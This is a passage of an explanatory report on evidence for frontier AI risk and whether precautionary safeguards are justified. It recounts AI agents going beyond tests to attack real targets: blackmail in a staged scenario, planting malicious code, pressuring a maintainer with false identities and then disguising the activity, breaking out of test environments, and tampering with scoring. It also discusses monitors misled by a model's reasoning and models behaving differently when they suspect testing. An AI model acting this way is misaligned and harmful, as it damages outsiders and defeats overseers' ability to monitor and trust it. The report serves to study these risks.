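A critic can object that developers took a scenario from theory, built tests around it and treated the results as confirmation. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace them, and many of the models resorted to blackmail. But Anthropic had deliberately left them hardly any other way to protect their goals. Such a result shows what a model does when a scenario pushes it towards one act, but little about how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

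Some of the sharpest criticism came from AISI itself, where Christopher Summerfield and colleagues in 2025 compared research on scheming AI to the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s. In those studies, scientists who hoped for a particular result relied on striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls.

Several times in 2026, models misbehaved towards real targets in ways that no researcher had scripted, which makes the critics' objection much weaker.

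### AISI's July test

In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network with a real internet connection. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the challenge and acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

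In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

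AISI accepted part of the blame. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge but still broke the rules.

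### The disclosures that drew in Brussels

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had got out of a sealed test environment during a staged evaluation and carried out a real breach of Hugging Face. Unlike AISI, OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet. Its monitoring at the time did not cover every run in which models used tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

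That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it eventually found four incidents. All four took place in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but the partner had left a connection open by mistake. Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off, as is usual in such tests.

| Model | Real target | What happened |
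|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The public repository for Python software, and its users | The model published a malicious package, which 15 systems installed, and got into a security company's database. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target | The model attacked the company in four runs, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. |
| An unreleased research model | Accounts of unrelated third parties | The model broke in, then stopped when it realised that the accounts were real. |
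| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third-party systems | The model broke in after it was unable to abort its task. |

These cases caused real harm, though much less than thresholds are meant to prevent. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in August, in which a model under development hacked an outside system after a testing company made a mistake.

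The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act exempts this kind of testing as research.

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face breach with a two-week pause in some training, which it announced on August 18. It also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026). Because gaining access is not in itself an attack, the September case is better evidence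 about OpenAI's containment than about what the model would do if it got out. OpenAI now runs its frontier training with no live internet access, and says it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

OpenAI has no autonomy threshold, so neither pause happened because a model had crossed one. In August it cited the breach and early signs that Astra might meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber, and said it needed an approach beyond its existing framework.

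### How much the incidents prove

The incidents show that AI agents can misbehave towards real victims, not only fictional ones. They are weaker evidence against the claim that tests invite misbehaviour, because every agent in AISI's and Anthropic's cases had been told to hack something and had the usual safeguards removed. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI saw no clear sign of it outside testing. Anthropic also searched about 481 million internal transcripts and found no further case as serious. But in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to misbehave in this way, so dividing the number of incidents by 481 million would understate how often models do so when they can. Only 9.2 million transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look.

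One piece of evidence comes from use rather than tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model trained for very long tasks after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed.

Little of this resembles the scenario of 2023. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. AISI's case was somewhat worse because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left behind. But no agent tried to break out of AISI's test environment.

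Omohundro was right that harmful behaviour could follow from an ordinary goal, without malice or any instruction to do harm. AISI describes the deception in its test in much the same way, as a by-product of an agent persisting with a hard task.

Anthropic has also found a more mundane cause in its own training, where some exercises reward a model for cheating or can't be solved honestly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 such exercises. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models did not go nearly as far in the same simulations. Anthropic doesn't consider these exercises the only cause, but to the extent that they are one, developers can reduce the danger by fixing their training.

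On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### Did Mythos 5 know its targets were real?

Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that the people and systems it attacked were simulated. If it had good reason to think so, the attacks were closer to an accident. Anthropic took roughly that view in July but later withdrew it, judging that the model's own words didn't support so strong a conclusion.

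AISI re-ran the July attack with simulated responses, so that nothing reached the internet. During a long task, a model works partly from a summary of its work so far. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually described an attack as harmful and out of bounds when asked directly. But it kept attacking in every run they observed, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

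The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was fake were often poor. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid reasons only for the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and found it to a lesser degree in other models, including OpenAI's.

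This pattern affects safeguards as well as blame. Developers often use one AI system to read another's reasoning and flag trouble. When Anthropic ran some of its newer monitors on the record of the Python attack, they missed the attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

### Models that suspect a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the three newer Anthropic models tested did so in 1% or fewer. The rate rose in OpenAI's newer models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

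Anthropic's improvement is less reassuring because the newer models also became better at spotting tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of runs, and its successors did so much more often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in a later test by the institute.

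A reassuring test result is less reliable if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 30% of runs when it believes the situation is real, but in only 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 10% of runs, researchers will measure an attack rate of about 27%. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, they will measure about 2% (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 30%), even though its treatment of real people hasn't changed.

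Researchers could look only at the runs in which the model did not suspect a test, but only four of 100 runs would qualify. Even if the model behaved well in all four, its true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as about 50%. A model may also suspect a test without writing that it does.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested seems to affect its behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports experiments in which covert misbehaviour rose when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, and fell when they increased it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 and judged that such awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company says little about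 the direction or size of the effect on those choices.

Alarming results can also mislead, because a model that believes its targets are fake may do things to them that it would never do to real people. In 89% of AISI's simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet.

That excuse has limits, because Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation. Their advice is sensible, but it doesn't include a way to work out how much to discount the 32%.

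Results also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of the Python attack, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, but they tried to deliver malicious code in 1% or fewer of the runs in AISI's challenges. The two tests do count somewhat different acts.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage of research by four models. AISI later found no unprompted sabotage by newer models, but when it started Mythos Preview partway through a sabotage attempt, the model continued 7% of the time. AISI cautions that models are increasingly aware of being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings because its words and actions may no longer be enough to assess it.

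### Cotra's concession

Some people who take the risk most seriously agree that the evidence is poor. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 25, 2026), Cotra called the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and said even that was generous. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or only better at those tests.

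Cotra argues that proposals for outside bodies to verify companies' safety claims are premature, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra thinks companies and outside investigators should first publish far more concrete evidence about the risk and about how well the companies' precautions work, so that readers can reach their own conclusions without relying on an evaluator's judgement.

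Publication would let rival companies copy methods that work, since they find it hard to share the details privately. It would also bring in scientists who don't profit from faster development and expose evaluators who were too friendly or not very good. Cotra admits that trade secrets and limited staff make full openness impossible. METR's own report on the Hugging Face breach described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

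Cotra thus concedes much of the critics' claim about evidence, at least for autonomy. If nobody can measure the risk well, a developer's statement that a model is above or below an autonomy threshold is largely an opinion. But Cotra does not conclude that the risk is small, because the same ignorance makes it hard to put a confident upper limit on the danger even a few months ahead. She wants companies to keep slowing down when their own safety work requires it.

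Critics who think the fears are unproven have as much reason as Cotra to want the evidence published. Anthropic has released the full transcript of Mythos 5's attack on the Python repository, so sceptics can read the model's reasoning and judge whether it was biased or merely confused. Outsiders have nothing comparable for most of the models that companies declare safe.

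## Why do developers act before harm is observed?

Developers act early because they think waiting for proof could do far more harm than adding a needless safeguard. Some harms cannot be undone, nobody can recall stolen model weights, safeguards take months to build, tests often fail to rule out a danger, and most victims would be people outside the company. These are good reasons to act before a disaster, but how much precaution is justified depends on numbers that nobody has measured well and that the developers largely choose themselves.

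### The developers' reasons

The fullest case for acting before harm is observed is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argues that biology favours the attacker because a contagious disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly on a huge scale. Much of the damage would therefore come before any response. He also argues that the few people able to start a plague today usually have careers and a lot to lose, and he fears that AI will give the same ability to people who don't.

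Amodei thinks the best objection is that people able to carry out an attack may never try. He would bet that no attack will happen immediately after one becomes widely possible. But he thinks it would be reckless to rely on this, because even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". That reasoning applies to any catastrophe, so it explains why the risk deserves attention but not how much to spend on reducing it.

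The second reason is the risk that someone will steal a model's weights. Google DeepMind wants to protect them because anyone who obtains a copy may be able to remove its safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, similarly point out that nobody can recall a model once its developer publishes the weights, and that people can run it where no one is watching. Although a company can repair a faulty filter on its own servers within days, it has no way to fix a stolen copy, so security has to be in place before the model is worth stealing.

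Safeguards also take time to get right. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said the company expected its upcoming models to reach its High threshold. OpenAI had already put early versions of its safeguards on weaker models such as o3, which helped it improve its filters and fix problems in its human reviews. Testing the safeguards was hard because most people who are good at attacking AI systems can't judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, and most biologists don't know how to attack a model, so OpenAI put the two groups in teams together.

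Starting late can also cause delays. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August 2026 pause, during which it strengthened its safeguards, delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model that may reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

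A more awkward reason is that the tests are weak. OpenAI admits that its biological assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and that they can't definitively predict misuse. But it considers it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the mismatch between a model's test results and its usefulness or danger in practice.

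Critics can fairly point out that the worse a company's tests are, the more often it will be unable to rule out a dangerous capability. If it then activates safeguards as a precaution, that decision may reflect the quality of its tests as much as the model's capabilities.

Finally, the company pays for the safeguards while the public gets most of the benefit. Amodei says Anthropic's biological filters come close to 5% of the cost of running some models, and worries that rivals will save money by dropping theirs. Bengio and colleagues also expect companies to invest too little in preventing harm to third parties. This is really an argument for regulation, since it implies that companies will do too little on their own.

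### Where the developers differ

The three companies disagree about what to do when a rival's model is just as capable but less well protected. Google DeepMind says this weakens the case for its own safeguards, since an attacker could use the other model, and warns that some protections have little social value unless the whole industry adopts them. OpenAI also expects some developers to take fewer precautions, so it concludes that society needs better defences outside the models, such as early detection of new diseases. Amodei wants laws that bind everyone.

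Google DeepMind and Amodei also treat the lack of attacks differently. Google DeepMind lists the history of similar incidents among the factors in a release decision, so evidence that few people attempt misuse could justify weaker safeguards. That is closer to what the critics ask for than anything in Amodei's essay, where he treats the absence of attackers as flimsy protection.

Google DeepMind also gives more weight to the drawbacks of precaution. It recommends the same level of security for its biological and cyber thresholds. For cyber, it argues that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage from stolen model weights, so tighter security is probably not worth the loss of innovation. For AI that can fully automate research, it recommends much tighter security despite that loss, but only if the rest of the field does the same.

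OpenAI has sometimes set a standard without mentioning cost. Its safety executive Johannes Heidecke said that even "one in 100,000 performance" would not be enough for detecting biological danger, Futurism reported. If he meant it literally, no existing safeguard would be good enough.

Amodei thinks his own company should act on weaker evidence than governments should. He writes that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to make significant sacrifices, but that laws also burden people who doubt the danger and may be right. He therefore wanted governments to begin with limited rules, mainly on transparency, and to go further only if the evidence became stronger.

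### A rule for deciding

The developers describe these judgements in words, but most of their reasoning fits a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe that the model would add each year without safeguards, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, *r* the share of the added risk that the safeguards remove, and *C* their yearly cost. The safeguards are worth having if:

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

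Suppose the loss would be $1 trillion, and safeguards costing $500 million a year would remove half of the added risk. The safeguards break even when the added risk, *p*, equals *C* ÷ (*L* × *r*), which is $500 million ÷ $500 billion, or 0.1% a year. If the model adds more risk than that, the company should act. If it adds only 0.01% a year, the safeguards prevent $50 million of expected loss a year, a tenth of their cost.

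Fifty years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising at either figure, so the historical record can't distinguish between them. A developer and a critic could therefore agree on every recorded fact and still reach opposite conclusions.

The other inputs matter as well. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| The loss is $200 billion. | 0.5% |
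| Half the attackers whom the safeguards would have stopped switch to another model, so the safeguards remove only a quarter of the risk. | 0.2% |
| The safeguards also cost society $2 billion a year in lost research. | 0.5% |
| The company counts only the $10 billion that it would lose itself. | 10% |
| The loss is $1 quadrillion, to represent a threat to civilisation. | 0.0001% |

A company that considered only its own losses would need to believe the yearly risk was 10% before it acted, a hundred times the threshold for society as a whole. If every attacker could switch to an equally good model without safeguards, *r* would be zero, and no probability of harm could justify one company acting alone.

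The rule also shows why Heidecke's standard is so demanding. Whether to add a safeguard is a separate decision from whether to release the model. A filter that stops only half of attacks can be well worth adding even if the remaining risk is too high to release the model.

### Who chooses the numbers?

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether a risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and its own governance bodies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees the company leaders' decisions. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

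Loose wording can change the meaning of a reported result. Amodei writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. The closest published figure, the 2.5 from Anthropic's planning trial, compared scores for written plans, not rates of success.

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack without AI is 0.05%. If AI triples attackers' chance of success, the yearly chance of an attack rises by 0.1 percentage points and the safeguards in the example just break even. If AI multiplies attackers' chance of success by 1.4, the uncertain central estimate from the Active Site trial, the yearly chance rises by only 0.02 points and the safeguards cost five times what they are worth.

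Developers have an incentive to understate risk as well as overstate it. A company that wants to release a model quickly can choose a low number for the added risk or overestimate how well its filters work. Publishing the inputs would let outsiders look for both kinds of bias.

### Can a guess justify anything?

Critics object that the rule looks precise but depends on a probability nobody can estimate. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI meaningless, because there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions". If the loss is large enough, the rule also justifies acting on almost any probability, such as one in a million in the quadrillion-dollar example.

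One reply is that any decision about safeguards implies an estimate of the risk, even if nobody has written it down. A company that saves $500 million by releasing a model without safeguards is acting as though the added risk is below 0.1%. This reply is correct, but it doesn't help anyone decide which estimate is right.

A better reply is to limit which dangers count. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarises five conditions for tracking a danger. These exclude many imaginary disasters, although OpenAI decides what counts as "plausible". Amodei also rejects the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake. He thinks people who argue on theoretical grounds that AI will inevitably seek power mistake a vague idea for proof.

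Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against the autonomy and AI research thresholds than against the biological ones. Forecasters of biological risk can start from past attacks and trials with novices, though that evidence is thin, while there is no comparable record of attempts and failures for loss of control.

Uncertainty also tends to favour action under this rule. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the added risk is 0.01% a year and a 10% chance that it is 1%. The average is 0.109% (0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%), just above the break-even point, so the rule favours the safeguards even though the developer thinks they are probably a waste of money. This is roughly the logic of precautionary activation. It is sound as long as the 10% is an honest estimate, but a developer that is never willing to rule out the higher figure will never switch the safeguards off.

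### The harm that precaution does

Safeguards can block useful work. OpenAI says it errs on the side of caution with the general public, withholding detailed instructions and laboratory troubleshooting that might help a novice do harm. Ordinary students and scientists need the same help. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* summarises, and then disputes, critics' view that precaution is likely to stifle innovation and block the benefits of AI.

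Those benefits could be large. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a new drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from target discovery to US approval, and 300 million people worldwide have rare diseases and are waiting for better treatments. If overcautious filters delay a treatment, people may die without anyone attributing their deaths to the filters, and a fair calculation has to include those deaths in *C*.

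But the loss to medicine from the safeguards is only the research they prevent or delay, which is probably worth much less than the total value of AI in medicine. Developers can reduce that loss further by giving vetted scientists fuller access. OpenAI promised this in 2025, and its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a programme, announced in May 2026, to help trusted developers build defences against pandemics. Vetting still disadvantages people without a recognised institution behind them, and they may include some of the students and independent researchers who would gain most from an expert adviser.

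### Would the money do more elsewhere?

Even if a safeguard is worth its cost, the same money might reduce risk more elsewhere. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that works on long-term risks, told Transformer that most of what should be done to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Batalis agreed that filling basic gaps in biosecurity would achieve more for the money. The obvious option is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences and suspicious customers. Public health is another, since disease surveillance and rapid vaccine production also help against natural outbreaks.

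Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. In early 2026, American law still didn't require any supplier to screen its orders. President Biden had ordered federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but President Trump rescinded that order and then missed the deadline for replacing it, according to Transformer.

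Amodei supports compulsory screening but calls it a complement to safeguards on AI, "not a substitute". But it seems to be partly a substitute. Suppose AI adds 0.2% a year to the risk, twice the break-even point in the example. If screening stopped 80% of these attacks, only 0.04% would remain, and the AI safeguards would no longer be worth $500 million. Critics are right that a serious screening law could weaken the case for strict filters.

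Until such a law exists, though, developers have to judge their safeguards without counting on it. An AI company can change its own model this month but can't order DNA suppliers to check their customers. Screening may also need help from AI safeguards. In Anthropic's tests with Claude Opus 4.6, models could design DNA fragments that assembled correctly or that evaded screening, but none could reliably do both, though a later model might.

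Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that several imperfect layers of defence are worth having because each can catch what another misses. This makes sense when the layers add little burden or are unlikely to fail together, but it doesn't justify adding another layer however great the burden.

### Near misses and test flights

Other industries also take precautions before anyone dies. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, whose makers have to test them before selling them. He wants outside testers to examine the most powerful models, and the government to be able to block those that pose unacceptable risks. Aviation regulators also collect reports of near misses so that they can fix a fault before it causes a crash.

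The Challenger disaster shows the danger of relying on a good record. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the shuttle had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch in 1986. But engineers had already seen damage to the type of seal that failed, so NASA ignored physical evidence of a fault rather than a purely imagined danger.

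The comparison therefore supports some thresholds better than others. Cyber and autonomy have had something like near misses, including the malicious code that a human maintainer rejected during AISI's test in July 2026. Biology has mostly had tests, which are less reliable than those for aircraft or drugs because nobody can check a biological threshold against a series of real attacks. Engineers, by contrast, can compare a wing's test results with how wings perform in flight, and drug regulators can follow patients after approval.

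Drug regulation also shows the harm that too much caution can do, as Amodei argues in the same essay. He complains that drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume most of them won't work. He thinks caution suits AI better than the medicines it helps to create, because AI brings unfamiliar dangers that develop very quickly. But his complaint shows how rules that began as sensible precautions can outlast the conditions that justified them.

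### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a harder version of the developers' problem, because their rules apply to everyone and are difficult to reverse. In a report to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its risks arrives. If policymakers act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work or do harm, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. The report deliberately recommends no particular policy.

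The dispute sharpened in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill aimed at catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed it, partly because they saw little scientific evidence of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In November 2024, Transformer noted that many people demanding "evidence-based" policy were also sceptical that AI could ever be catastrophic.

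Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, gave the accelerationists' version of this argument. Casper and colleagues quote him as wanting governments to keep existing rules until they understood the "marginal risks" of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of ordinary computer systems. This is a reasonable request. It is close to the *p* in the decision rule, and Google DeepMind makes a similar comparison with other public models. The weakness in his position is that it leaves open who will measure the marginal risk and what should happen in the meantime.

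Others who call for evidence do not oppose regulation. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) say in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that steering AI well depends on evidence, and that politics doesn't guarantee that evidence will be considered. In an earlier article, Bommasani and other colleagues asked for a high standard of evidence only before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

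Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence can stop the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish embarrassing results. Their example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation, intended first to find out more about the risks. A duty to test a model and report the results burdens companies much less than a ban, and is useful even if the results are reassuring.

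They also compare calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. This part of their argument is weaker. By the mid-1960s, scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and tobacco companies were disputing it. For biological attacks with AI, much of the evidence is missing. The comparison would fit better if a company hid or dismissed its own alarming test results.

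The decision rule shows why better evidence is worth paying for. The developer who sees a 90% chance that the added risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 1% can expect a net benefit of only $45 million a year from acting now. If it could learn the true figure first, it would pay for safeguards only if the risk was 1%, and the expected net benefit would rise to $450 million a year. Perfect information would therefore be worth $405 million a year. A real study would provide less than that, but even a large laboratory trial would cost a small fraction of $405 million.

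Many people who disagree about the size of the danger agree on this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, urges policymakers to establish "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers. Amodei took the same view of legislation until 2026, when he decided that transparency was no longer enough. His main evidence was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. Yet the compulsory tests he now proposes also cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he writes only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomy "may not be far behind". By his own standard of matching rules to evidence, the case for binding rules is strongest for cyber risks, and he still has to make a separate case for the other risks.

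## Do precautionary safeguards show that developers cry wolf?

Since 2019, developers have several times held back a model or added safeguards before anyone was hurt, and no catastrophe has followed. Critics see these as false alarms. One does look false in hindsight, OpenAI's own tests later supported another, and the rest are unsettled. The lack of a disaster is weak evidence for either side in any of these cases.

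### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

In February 2019, more than four years before the first threshold policy, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would release only a much smaller version and withhold the full model's weights, training code and data. The company worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. These harms were far milder than those later thresholds cover, and OpenAI had not set a threshold in advance. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

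OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, in May, August and November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the delay was meant to give researchers time to reduce the risks and the public time to grow more suspicious of what it read. In August OpenAI also said that a worrying finding by one of its research partners, or malicious use of the version it had just put out, might stop the final release.

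OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, even though its partners had found that GPT-2 could do much of what the company feared. People surveyed by Cornell University gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already in circulation. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained copies to produce propaganda for four extremist positions. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing.

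The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) points out that by 2024 anyone could train a model of that class for about $20. Much larger models were also openly available by then. The warning was more accurate as a forecast about later models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert influence operations had used its models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, has compared the episode to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

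Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that he applauded the intent behind OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His assessment still seems about right. The delay was short and OpenAI ended it once it had the evidence, but the publicity was out of proportion to the danger.

### A decision partly made in advance

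The best-known precautionary activation came in May 2025, when Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed them. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tests for weapons work, and some outside testers thought it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

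But Anthropic had made part of the decision before it had those results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put the stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready early, and it expected to need practice. Because the activation was partly practice, it is poor evidence either that Opus 4 was dangerous or that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, especially since Anthropic said openly that it didn't know whether the model needed the protections.

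The main safeguard was a set of filters, themselves language models, that checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of material, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past all of a model's defences, because its advisers thought a weapon-maker would need help over a long period, not just one answer. It also paid outsiders to look for such jailbreaks. They and other testers found a few that might have worked, and Anthropic says it found ways to fix them.

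Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One slows how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which would give staff more chance to notice.

Anthropic did not apply stricter protections to every model it released. It launched Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 but kept Sonnet 4 under the older, lighter protections because it found that the model did not come close to the levels of concern. It did the same with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in October 2025.

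### OpenAI and Google in the summer of 2025

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology. It trained the model to refuse more requests and added a two-stage monitor, in which a fast filter picked out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model checked whether the answers were dangerous. In August it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

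That month Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company added mitigations while it continued testing.

Three companies adopted extra safeguards within about ten weeks. This could mean that their models had all become more capable, or that nobody wanted to look less careful than Anthropic. OpenAI's handling of its open-weight models is some evidence against pure imitation. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger version to be as good as possible at dangerous biology, concluded that even this version fell short of its High threshold, and published the weights. A company that wanted to appear alarmed could easily have reported that it couldn't rule out the danger.

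### More evidence in 2026

In 2026 developers could point to more evidence of what their models had done. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with level 3 protections in February, it could cite tests in which the model had succeeded at parts of DNA design. But trained biologists who used the model to write virus protocols still made errors that would have caused the protocols to fail. Two months later Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could build working cyberattacks.

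OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a precaution that later testing supported, since the company went from doubt to a firm finding in less than a month. A sceptic can discount this because OpenAI made both judgements itself. Still, a precautionary policy is supposed to work this way, with a doubt leading to a temporary restriction, more tests and then an answer.

### The charge

David Sacks has made the crying-wolf argument most prominently. In April 2026, then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, he said on the *All-In* podcast that whenever Anthropic scares people, one has to ask whether it is a tactic, "part of their Chicken Little routine", or real. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes both this remark and his answer. He gave the company credit on cyber and called the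 danger "more on the real side", because models that get better at writing code will also get better at finding and combining flaws.

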